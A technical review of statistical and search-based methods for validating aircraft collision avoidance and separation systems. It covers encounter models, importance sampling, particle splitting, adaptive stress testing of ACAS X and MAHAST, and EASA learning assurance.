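An encounter model is a statistical model that generates realistic close encounters. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* how they built one at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA's TCAS office. They collected nine months of data from more than 120 radars across the United States, covering 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned transponder codes and 2.9 million by aircraft using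 the common code for visual flight.

A coarse search found 5.2 million pairs of aircraft that came near each other. A stricter test, modelled on the one TCAS uses to declare a threat, and track-quality checks reduced these to 943,386. The team then set aside pairs in which both aircraft were flying visually, since a separate model covers them. They also removed encounters in military and other special-use airspace, along with formation flights and parallel runway approaches, where aircraft are close on purpose. That left 411,867 encounters. Outside special-use airspace, the counts give about one encounter every 45 flight hours (the report rounds to 48).

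Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including the altitude layer, the class of airspace, both aircraft's speeds, turn rates and climb rates, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them at the closest point. The team sorted the values into bins and counted how often each combination occurred. They stored the counts in a Bayesian network, which is a set of probability tables plus a diagram showing which variables depend on which. For example, 22,504 of the 197,960 encounters in the lowest altitude layer took place in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. When the software has drawn the lowest layer for a new encounter, it draws Class B with a probability of 11.4%, then draws the variables that depend on both layer and class. A second network changes the two aircraft's turn and climb rates from one second to the next. It models both aircraft together because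 a controller has often started to intervene by this stage, which correlates their manoeuvres.

The software first samples the situation at the point where the aircraft are closest, then works backwards to find where each aircraft must start. A simulated encounter normally runs from 40 seconds before the closest point to 10 seconds after it. If one aircraft is slowly overtaking another, the two may already be close 40 seconds before that point, so the software starts the encounter earlier to give the collision avoidance system enough time to respond.

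*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the encounter sets drawn from this and related models as generally accepted standards for measuring collision avoidance. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022) adapted the American model to produce the Revised Encounter Model for Europe (CREME), which they present in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists the other American models, some of which rest on much less data.

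| Model | Data | Encounters covered |
|---|---|---|
| US correlated, 2008 | More than 120 radars, 21 million hours by aircraft with individual codes | Two aircraft with transponders, at least one likely to be in contact with ATC |
| US correlated, extended | More than 200 radars, over 500,000 flight hours | The same |
| CREME, 2022 | Over 12 million flight hours in nine countries, 2015–18 | At least one aircraft under ATC |
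| US unconventional | More than 96,000 tracks | Gliders, balloons, ultralights and airships |
| US oceanic "due regard" | Over 10,000 flight hours | State aircraft in international airspace without ATC |
| US air ambulance | 758 flight hours from one operator | Air ambulance helicopters only |

Some aircraft in the 2008 data were already responding to TCAS. If a crew followed its advice and missed the other aircraft by 600 feet, the model records a 600-foot miss, although without TCAS the two might have collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not remove the effects of TCAS because the radar data did not show which aircraft carried it. They expected little bias, partly because American pilots responded to relatively few advisories. Dean and colleagues, whose data included messages announcing the advisories, removed the effects where such a message existed.

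### The risk ratio

Analysts simulate each encounter at least twice, once without the new system and once with it, keeping everything else the same. The risk ratio compares the results:

risk ratio = P(NMAC | encounter, with system) / P(NMAC | encounter, without system)

If 2,000 out of a million encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 250 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.125 and the system removes 87.5% of the risk. TCAS achieves a similar reduction, roughly eightfold, when one aircraft carries it. Katz and colleagues put the reduction at about 62-fold, a risk ratio of 0.016, when both aircraft carry it and both crews follow its advice.

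The ratio is a net figure. Of the 250 remaining NMACs, perhaps 200 are encounters that the system failed to resolve and 50 would have ended safely if it had done nothing. Simulating every encounter with and without the system distinguishes the two groups. This is also why Kochenderfer and colleagues keep harmless encounters in their model, since a system can only induce an NMAC in an encounter that would otherwise have been safe. For a learned system, the induced NMACs should be counted separately because they are new hazards that no earlier safety assessment covers.

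Readers should also check which quantity is the numerator of a ratio. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a simulation study of learned separation for air taxis, divides collisions without intervention by collisions with it, so a higher number is better. The study accounts for airborne collision avoidance by multiplying the estimated collision probability by an assumed risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X, which reduces the estimate 200-fold, rather than by simulating it. That may be reasonable for comparing separation methods, because the same factor applies to each, but it is a weak basis for an absolute collision rate. The encounters that a learned policy fails to resolve may also be unusually hard for ACAS X.

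### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo simulation means drawing encounters as the model generates them and counting. If k of N independent runs end in an NMAC, the estimate of the probability p is k/N. The count has a variance of Np(1 − p), so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

For small p this is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of NMACs, so a 10% error requires about 100 of them. At p = 10⁻⁷, that takes

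N ≈ 1 / (10⁻⁷ × 0.1²) = 10⁹

or a billion runs. Katz and colleagues say that a probability of 10⁻⁹ calls for billions of encounters, and by this formula even a billion would give a relative error of 100%.

Probabilities this small arise in practice. Jets currently collide once per 650 million flight hours. If one NMAC in ten is a collision and an encounter happens every 45 hours, the probability of an NMAC is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. This estimate shows only the rough scale, because it combines worldwide jet collisions with an encounter rate for all kinds of American traffic.

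A billion runs may be practical if each takes a hundredth of a second, since 1,000 processors would finish in under three hours. If each run simulates a busy sector and takes a minute, the same study needs 1,900 processor-years. Developers also have to repeat the work whenever they change the system. Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment, and they single out the burden of rerunning the simulations after each update.

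### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability density that the encounter model gives to encounter x, and let I(x) be 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that analysts want is

p = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by another density q(x) changes nothing, as long as q is above zero wherever an NMAC is possible:

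p = ∫ I(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over encounters drawn from q. So the analyst draws N encounters from q, gives each the weight w = p(x)/q(x), and estimates

p ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a study of TCAS. They draw each encounter from the model, then replace its horizontal and vertical miss distances with new draws. The new horizontal distance is below 500 feet in 95% of cases. The vertical distance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 feet, which puts about 18% of cases below 100 feet. So about 17% of encounters are NMACs unless someone takes avoiding action.

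The weights correct this distortion. Suppose that in the original model only 2% of encounters pass within 0.1 nautical miles horizontally and 1% within 100 feet vertically (both percentages are invented). An encounter within that horizontal range and with a vertical miss distance of 50 feet then has a weight of about 0.001, so a thousand such NMACs in the simulation count as about one.

An ideal q would draw only encounters that end in an NMAC, each in proportion to p(x). Every weight would equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this q requires knowing p already. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds. The analyst chooses a family of distributions q(x; v) with adjustable parameters v, draws a batch of encounters, and picks the parameters that make the dangerous ones in the batch most likely:

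new v = the value that maximises Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) ln q(xᵢ; v)

This minimises the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the ideal distribution and q. Early batches may contain no NMACs, so the analyst first treats the closest 10% of encounters as dangerous and tightens the threshold each round. Suppose vertical miss distances initially follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2,000 feet. The closest tenth lie within about 210 feet and average about 100, so the next round uses a mean of 100 feet. Once the threshold matches the definition of an NMAC, the analyst fixes q and draws a fresh batch for the final estimate.

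### How a poor choice of q misleads

The same procedure can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. Imagine a system that reacts too late in one encounter in a million and, in nine encounters in a million, turns an aircraft that was safely clear into the path of another. The true probability of an NMAC is 10⁻⁵. The only failures in the early batches happened to be late reactions, so q now produces late reactions in half of all samples and bad turns in one sample in 100 million.

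The analyst draws 10,000 encounters. About 5,000 are late reactions with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶ each, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶ with a reported relative error of 1%. The estimate is ten times too low, but nothing in the results suggests a problem, because no bad turn appeared to produce the usual warning sign of a few samples with most of the total weight. A study of this size has a one in 10,000 chance of including a bad turn, whose weight of 900 would push the estimate up to 0.09. Almost every study therefore gives the wrong answer, even though the method is unbiased and the average over endless repetitions is exactly 10⁻⁵.

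The sampling scheme for the TCAS study has a mild version of this weakness, because it concentrates on aircraft that would pass very close if nobody acted. Only 5% of its samples have a horizontal miss distance above 500 feet. That suits TCAS, which moves aircraft vertically and hardly affects how far apart they pass horizontally. A system that also turns aircraft could bring together two that would otherwise have passed a mile apart, so a study of it needs many more samples with large miss distances. Dean and colleagues allow for this in CREME. Their safety set for current traffic contains only encounters with horizontal miss distances below 500 feet, while the set for drones that can manoeuvre sideways includes distances up to 3 nautical miles, and its encounters start about four minutes before the closest point.

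A common precaution is to draw some encounters, perhaps a tenth, from the original model. No weight can then exceed 10, which limits how much one unexpected failure can distort the estimate. The precaution would not have found the bad turns, though, because they would appear about once in 1.1 million samples and the analyst drew only 10,000. Analysts need another way to find failures before they choose q, such as adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures.

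### Multilevel splitting and particle systems

Multilevel splitting leaves the encounter model unchanged. It divides the path to a collision into stages and spends more computing on runs that have already become dangerous. If D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ are increasingly dangerous sets of situations, each inside the one before, and Dₘ is a collision, then

p = γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₘ

where γₖ is the probability of reaching stage k for a run that has reached stage k − 1. Each factor can be large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs.

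The interacting particle system (IPS) is a version of this idea that Henk Blom and colleagues in the Netherlands have applied to air traffic. A "particle" is one simulated traffic situation, including the positions of the aircraft and the condition of their equipment and crews. The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate N particles until each reaches the next stage or runs out of time.
2. Record the fraction that reached it as the estimate of γₖ.
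3. Discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again, then repeat from the new starting points.

Copies of the same particle diverge because wind, navigation errors and reaction times vary at random. The product of the recorded fractions is an unbiased estimate of p if the simulated process is Markov, as in an MDP.

Splitting the estimate into stages can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ is split into six stages, each with probability 0.1 and 1,000 runs. The squared relative error of one stage is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the stages were independent, the squared relative error of the product would be about 0.054, giving a relative error of 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 18 million runs for the same precision, compared with 6,000 shorter runs here. Real stages are not independent, because the survivors of a difficult stage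 may all descend from a few particles and share their peculiarities, so the true error is usually larger.

*Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) applies a related technique to drones that must avoid other traffic. Subset simulation makes small random changes to the survivors and keeps the changes that stay within the current stage, rather than copying the survivors and letting chance separate them. This could reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of ten or more compared with plain Monte Carlo.

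### A head-on encounter in free flight

*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Blom, Bakker and Krystul, 2007) shows both how well splitting can work and how it can fail. It concerns "free flight", a proposed system in which crews keep their own aircraft separated without a controller. Two aircraft start about 250 km apart at the same altitude and fly straight at each other at 240 metres per second each, so they would collide after a little under nine minutes if nobody acted. The simulation lasts ten minutes and includes failures of communication, equipment and crew decision-making.

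The authors defined eight stages. In the first, the aircraft are only predicted to come too close within eight minutes, and in the last they collide. The table gives the fractions from one run.

| Stage | Size of the zone | Prediction time | Fraction reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 NM, 1,000 ft | 8 min | 0.993 |
| 2 | 5 NM, 1,000 ft | 2.5 min | 0.295 |
| 3 | 5 NM, 1,000 ft | 1.5 min | 0.040 |
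| 4 | 5 NM, 1,000 ft | None | 0.00027 |
| 5 | 2.5 NM, 1,000 ft | None | 0.206 |
| 6 | 1.25 NM, 500 ft | None | 0.427 |
| 7 | 0.5 NM, 250 ft | None | 0.855 |
| 8 | 0.054 NM, 131 ft | None | 0.810 |

The fractions multiply to 1.93 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly all the protection comes before stage 4, which is roughly an actual loss of separation. Only about 3 in a million encounters reach that stage, but 6% of those end in a collision. Such rare but severe failures make precursor counts misleading, although a head-on encounter at the same altitude is close to the worst case.

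Ordinary IPS did not produce these figures. It typically returned zero from stage 4 onwards, because the main cause of collisions was a failure of the communication system that both aircraft relied on. This failure is so rare that few or no particles had it at the start, and copying the surviving particles cannot introduce it if none of them has it. An analyst who trusted the result would have reported a collision probability of zero. Blom, Ma and Bakker (2018), in *Interacting Particle System-based Estimation of Reach Probability*, note that earlier air traffic studies needed very large numbers of particles to stop the useful ones from dying out.

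The 2007 study solved the problem by combining splitting with importance sampling. It sorted all situations into four groups, according to whether communication was working and whether the crew of one aircraft could make decisions. It kept 5,000 particles in each group, made switches between groups artificially frequent, and corrected the weights to compensate. Ten runs of 20,000 particles gave a mean collision probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, or about 4%. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 3 billion runs for that precision. Encounters in which communication had failed but the crew could still make decisions contributed 98.4% of the risk.

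The remedy worked because the authors knew which failure to put in a group of its own. Splitting also requires danger to build up in stages that can be defined in advance. A learned policy that fails suddenly has few intermediate stages, so one of the conditional probabilities remains almost as hard to estimate as the original probability.

### What no sampling method repairs

All these methods estimate the probability of an NMAC within the encounter model. If the model is wrong, they find the wrong answer faster.

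Errors are most likely in the tail of the model, where data are scarce. By the 3/n limit, a kind of encounter that never appeared among the 411,867 recorded ones could make up about 7 in a million of all encounters. If each of these ended in an NMAC, they alone would put the rate at about ten times the benchmark of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Kochenderfer and colleagues also add one to every count in their tables, so that no combination has zero probability. They recorded no encounters in Class B airspace above 18,000 feet, yet the model assigns it a probability of 1 in 7,722 between 18,000 and 29,000 feet. This is probably harmless, but it shows that a convention for filling empty cells can add probabilities more than a hundred times larger than the one being estimated. The model also spreads values evenly within each bin, so it cannot show whether a horizontal distance of 100 feet is as likely as 500, since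 both fall in its closest bin, from 0 to about 600 feet.

Comparing generated encounters with radar data checks the common cases much better than the rare ones. Flight tests help check how the simulation models aircraft and sensors, but test pilots have to keep a safe distance throughout. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of the main ACAS X version flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to validate their simulation tools.

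Another weakness of simulation is its treatment of human errors that share a cause. Suppose each of two crews fails to follow an advisory 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both crews fail in 1% of encounters. If the failures always share a cause, such as a controller giving instructions that contradict the advisory, both fail in 10%. The simulated rate depends on which of these the designers assume. The free-flight study found its dominant risk only because its model included a communication failure that affected both aircraft. When the researchers made the relevant systems 100 times more reliable in the model, the collision probability also fell 100-fold, so an error in the assumed reliability would have changed the estimate in proportion.

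Finally, the new system may change the traffic. The American model describes encounters that human controllers did not prevent in 2007 and 2008. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against applying it without care to drones, which controllers may handle differently. They also say it is unsuitable for studying conflict rates or the load on a sector, because it begins after separation has been lost. Researchers can therefore use it to test a collision avoidance system that acts in the last minute, but not an AI controller that acts five minutes earlier and affects which encounters happen. Testing such a controller requires a simulation of the whole sector, such as the UK's digital twin. Dean and colleagues had no recorded encounters involving drones, so they assumed that drones trigger collision avoidance in much the same way as piloted aircraft. For air taxis, Airspace Encounter Models marks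 every pairing with other traffic as unknown.

Analysts can rebuild an encounter model once the new system is in service, but data accumulate slowly in a limited trial. A one-sector trial with 131,000 flight hours a year would record about 2,900 encounters annually at the average American rate, and would take about 140 years to match the 2008 dataset.

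## Searching for failures with adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works well only if the analyst knows roughly where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for them by using reinforcement learning to train a second program, the tester, to disturb a simulated encounter until the system under test fails. Its developers first applied it to ACAS X, and other researchers later applied it to a learned system that separates aircraft in dense traffic.

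### Finding failures and estimating their probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three separate safety validation tasks. Let x be the full sequence of disturbances in one simulated encounter, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, their reaction times and the error in each sensor reading. As before, p(x) is its probability density, and F is the set of sequences that end in an NMAC.

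- Falsification: find any x in F.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the x in F with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the integral of p(x) over F.

Falsification requires only one counterexample, but a single counterexample is not enough to estimate the probability of failure. Suppose system A can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in a million per encounter, and system B can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. B fails 100 times as often as A, even though A's most likely failure is ten times as likely as any of B's.

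Falsification alone is too easy for collision avoidance, because a pilot determined to hit another aircraft often can. AST therefore searches for the most likely failure, which is more useful to a designer.

### The tester's reward

AST treats the simulation as an MDP in which the tester chooses the actions. The state is everything in the simulation, including the internal memory of the system under test, and each action is the disturbance for the next time step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the tester this reward:

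R(s, x) = R_E, if the encounter ends in a failure

R(s, x) = −d, if it ends without one

R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every step before the end

Here x is the disturbance at a single step, R_E is a non-negative constant, and d is the miss distance. The last line penalises improbable disturbances. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the tester earns the most reward by finding the most probable path to a failure. Suppose one path consists of a single violent manoeuvre with a probability of one in a billion, and another consists of four mildly unusual manoeuvres with a probability of 1 in 20 each. Their log-probabilities total −20.7 and −12.0, so the four mild manoeuvres earn the higher reward.

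*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) started from a reward of minus infinity for every encounter without an NMAC. Near and wide misses therefore scored the same, and the search was little better than random. Subtracting the miss distance instead steers the search towards closer encounters, but imperfectly. Passing 150 feet directly above another aircraft and passing 550 feet to its side are both 50 feet short of an NMAC, but the first scores −150 and the second −550.

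The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program, so the researchers could neither read nor set its internal state. They controlled the simulator's random numbers instead. Each second, the tester picks a seed, a number that fixes all the random draws for that second. Replaying the same seeds from the start recreates the same situation exactly. The method therefore requires no knowledge of how the system works, so testing a neural network this way is no harder than testing a rule-based system.

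Monte Carlo tree search chooses the seeds. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each path is an encounter. At a situation s that it has visited before, it usually follows the seed a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search explores. The square root favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. From time to time, the search adds a new random seed. Once it leaves the known part of the tree, it picks seeds at random until the encounter ends, then updates the averages along the path.

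### A two-aircraft example

In the ACAS X studies, the tester controlled only how the pilots flew when they weren't following an advisory. The sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed advisories, responding after five seconds to an initial advisory and after three seconds to a later one. AST can also vary response delays and sensor errors, but it did not do so in these experiments.

In one encounter that the search found, two aircraft turn towards each other, which shortens the time available, and aircraft 1 changes its climb rate twice. ACAS X then advises aircraft 1, the higher of the two, to climb. During the five seconds before its pilot responds, the aircraft cross in altitude, so aircraft 1 begins its climb from below the other. ACAS X reverses the advice, but the pilot needs another three seconds to react, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. Each piece of advice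 was reasonable when ACAS X gave it, and the failure came from the timing.

The encounter model gives this path a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. With R_E set to zero, the tester's total reward is the logarithm of that number, about −40. A miss of 1,000 feet would subtract 1,000 from the reward for the distance alone, so the tester selects even very improbable manoeuvres if they produce an NMAC.

The density can be mistaken for a probability, but its value depends on the units of measurement. If the analyst measured climb rates in feet per minute instead of feet per second, the density would fall by a factor of 60 for every climb rate drawn, or by about 10⁷¹ over 40 draws, with no change in the danger. Lee and colleagues used densities to compare the relative likelihood of encounters. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino,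 2023) objects even to that, and warns that readers may mistake densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk. The objection seems right for comparing kinds of failure. The density describes one exact path, and a kind of failure with a lower peak density may include far more similar paths and so be more likely overall.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 two-aircraft starting points and found an NMAC from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found one from 25 of 100. They also ran tree search and plain random search for equal times on two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more NMACs as its time increased, while random search found none.

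The 18% shows that a tester with control over both pilots can often produce an NMAC. It is not a failure rate, because it depends on the tester as much as on ACAS X. In nearly six million encounters from the same family of models, a later version of ACAS X had an NMAC probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 5,700.

The researchers grouped the failures by hand. Besides altitude crossings during the pilot's delay, they found sharp turns, pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory, and level aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived towards each other. Most NMACs had several causes. The three-aircraft searches also exposed a deadlock. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same target climb rate, so they closed horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem, but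 the result still supports the method because the search found a real design flaw without guidance on where to look.

Lee and colleagues then searched for encounters that one system handled and the other did not. They ran two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the tester for making only ACAS X fail. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting points. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 paths, and those 28 came from 10 starting points. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39 paths from 22 starting points.

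In one of the 28, the aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet a minute. TCAS issued no advisory, and the aircraft missed each other. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could comply. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. A favourable risk ratio can conceal induced NMACs like this one. The researchers judged all 28 to be operationally rare, and linked some to the deliberate choice to have ACAS X alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms.

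The results went to the ACAS X team and contributed to the system's certification case. NASA researchers later tested ACAS sXu, a version for small drones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures much more efficiently. In a related case study, Lipkis and Agogino defined a failure as passing within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, and trained a tester that produced one in 97% of runs.

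### MAHAST: attacking a learned separation system

In 2023 Guo, Brittain and Wei, in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, applied the idea of AST to a deep reinforcement learning system that two of them had developed. It keeps aircraft apart by telling each to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Their framework, Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing (MAHAST), has three testers:

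- The dynamic tester takes over one, two or five aircraft and controls their speeds with a neural network.
- The static tester leaves every aircraft to the separation system but changes the speed limits. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the number of failures for settings it has not tried and picks the next one by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the prediction.
- The hybrid tester chooses the minimum speed and the number of hostile aircraft, then controls those aircraft.

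The test sector has two fixed routes that cross once. In each episode, 30 Airbus A320s enter at intervals of four to six minutes, and each receives a new speed instruction every 12 seconds. The baselines make the same choices at random. The measure is the average number of aircraft that come into conflict per episode.

| What the tester controls | MAHAST | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 1 aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
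| Speeds of 2 aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Speeds of 5 aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Minimum speed limit | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed limits | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed limit and 1, 2 or 5 aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The first three rows are averages over 200 episodes. The other rows show results for the worst setting found, which tend to be overestimates because each is the highest of several noisy averages.

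The random column may be the more important one. Random search found no NMACs in ACAS X, but in this system a single aircraft choosing its speed at random put 1.2 aircraft per episode into conflict. Failures of this system are not rare, so a guided search adds less, and with five hostile aircraft it added almost nothing.

Guo and colleagues also tested aircraft that had lost communication and held their speed. MAHAST did better than random choices in 11 of 12 combinations and slightly worse in the other (3.14 against 3.26). In the worst case, with five hostile aircraft and ten out of contact, 13 of the 30 aircraft came into conflict.

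The separation system can act only by changing speed, which may explain the large result for speed limits. The system normally has a range of 156 to 346 knots, but the static tester could narrow this to between 280 and 300 knots, leaving almost no room for adjustment. A designer would want to know about such a limit, but it is a different problem from a policy that chooses poor actions.

Another important difference is that MAHAST's reward, unlike AST's, has no term for likelihood. The dynamic tester receives a reward of 1 for coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft, a smaller reward between 3 and 10 miles, and nothing beyond that. The search therefore shows what hostile aircraft could do rather than how the system is most likely to fail. The failures are apparently losses of separation at 3 miles, which are much milder than NMACs.

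The paper describes the failures as diverse because some are caused by aircraft behaviour, some by settings and some by both. It does not measure how much the failures within each group differ. Its breakdown by the aircraft involved is more informative. Conflicts between two aircraft that both obey the separation system are the most worrying, since a cooperative pilot cannot prevent them. With one hostile aircraft, MAHAST put 0.18 aircraft per episode into such conflicts, and random choices put 0.17. With two hostile aircraft, MAHAST put in more than random choices (0.34 against 0.21), but with five it put in fewer (0.17 against 0.27). Most of its advantage over random choices came from steering hostile aircraft into others.

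### Newer applications

AST has also been used outside aviation. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists applications to driving software, electric ferries and planners based on large language models. For the planners, the disturbances are small changes to the prompt. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same formulation to ships.

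The newer work closest to air traffic uses related search methods. *AutoODD* (2025) uses Bayesian search to find failures in AirTrack, a vision system that detects other aircraft. These failures may appear only in particular combinations of weather, cloud, season and background. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) concentrates tests on situations where failure seems likely given the task, while keeping the tests varied. This took less than half the effort of random testing. In air traffic, one such situation might be crossing tracks on which two aircraft will reach the intersection at the same time. None of these studies tests a system that issues clearances for a whole sector.

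### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no NMAC, either none was reachable from that starting point or the search missed one. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true for the 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found none.

If an AST search finds no failures, the tester cannot apply the 3/n limit used for random tests without failures, because they did not draw the encounters from the model.

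The value of a search that finds no failures depends on how often the search finds failures that exist. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is reachable. If the search finds reachable NMACs 80% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to 17%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to 44%. Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in the system and counting how many the search finds, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

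### Implausible failures and near duplicates

The failures that adaptive stress testing finds are only as realistic as its model of disturbances. The ACAS X simulation left out the traffic alerts that warn crews before an advisory, so it exaggerated how often pilots would suddenly manoeuvre towards a nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues also doubted whether the aircraft in another encounter could have reached their starting positions. Since a path's density is not a probability, experts have to judge which failures to dismiss as unrealistic, and an expert who expects the system to be safe may dismiss too many.

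AST's reward directs it towards the single most likely failure, so with enough training its best results will all be minor variations of one path, as Lipkis and Agogino point out. The 28 ACAS X failures found from 10 starting points should therefore count as at most 10 separate findings.

One remedy is to learn the whole distribution of failures instead of finding only the most likely ones. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the approach to a car and one other vehicle at a four-way junction. A busy air traffic sector has many more aircraft than this example has vehicles, and its encounters last much longer.

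### From found failures to a probability

Failures found by AST can show an importance sampler where to draw its samples. If x* is the disturbance that the tester would choose at some step, and the ordinary disturbances average zero, Lipkis and Agogino sample that step from

q(x) = ε p(x) + (1 − ε) p(x − x*)

Most draws then fall around the tester's choice, a small share ε comes from the original model, and the usual weights p/q correct the result.

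They tried this on a toy problem with a known answer. An aircraft drifts sideways at random over ten steps and fails if it lands too far from the runway's centre line. The true probability of failure is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 trillion landings on average to produce one failure. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million samples, their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

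This is a large reduction, but the problem was very easy because the aircraft took no corrective action and could fail in only two ways, which mirrored each other. The tester learned both because training started from positions on either side of the line. From any one starting position, it learns only the more likely failure. Lipkis and Agogino report that an incompletely trained tester consistently leads to estimates that are too low, which is more dangerous than overestimating. Long encounters also make the estimates less reliable.

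### Regression tests and retraining

Developers can also save the random seeds that produced each failure and replay them on every new version. This regression test takes little compute, but a pass is weak evidence of safety. If the new version issues its first advisory one second earlier, the aircraft fly differently from then on, and the old manoeuvres may no longer be the dangerous ones. A new search that compares the old and new versions, as Lee and colleagues did with TCAS and ACAS X, is a stronger test because it can adapt to the change.

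The same weakness affects retraining. Suppose a policy ignores climb rates, and the search returns 500 failures in which a climbing aircraft meets a level one from the left. Training on these cases may teach the policy to turn right whenever traffic appears on the left. It would then pass all 500 and still fail when the climbing aircraft comes from the right. Guo and colleagues suggest using the failures MAHAST finds to improve the separation system, but they did not retrain it to test this.

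A better test uses a kind of disturbance that was absent from training. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) comes close to this. It trained a drone policy on small, artificial errors in its observations, then tested it against false satellite-navigation signals that distorted where obstacles appeared to be. The policy kept steadier clearances than the alternatives. But most policies still reached their goal, and the attack mainly caused detours, so the experiment provides little evidence about preventing collisions.

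Retraining can also make ordinary performance worse. The ACAS X designers could have reduced the NMACs from sudden manoeuvres by alerting earlier, but this would have caused more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely. Developers who retrain on found failures therefore also need to rerun the ordinary encounter set and count the new NMACs and extra instructions.

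## Declared operating conditions, learning assurance and the present rules

A failure found by a search counts against a system only if the system was meant to work in the conditions where it failed. When Guo and colleagues narrowed the permitted speeds to between 280 and 300 knots, their separation system let many more aircraft come into conflict. If the designers meant it to cope with such a narrow range, those conflicts are failures of the policy. Otherwise, they need a way to detect the narrow range and stop the system from giving instructions.

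EASA wants developers to settle such questions early by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the learned component is designed to work. The ODD is the starting point of learning assurance, EASA's term for the activities that show a model was trained on adequate data and performs on cases it was not trained on. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, describes learning assurance as the counterpart of development assurance, which is used for conventional software and does not suit systems developed from data because it relies on detailed requirements.

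### The W-shaped process

Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's early explanation of the change, which was that assurance should shift towards the data (whether they are correct, complete and representative) and towards the learning process and its verification. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will also perform adequately on operational data it was not trained on.

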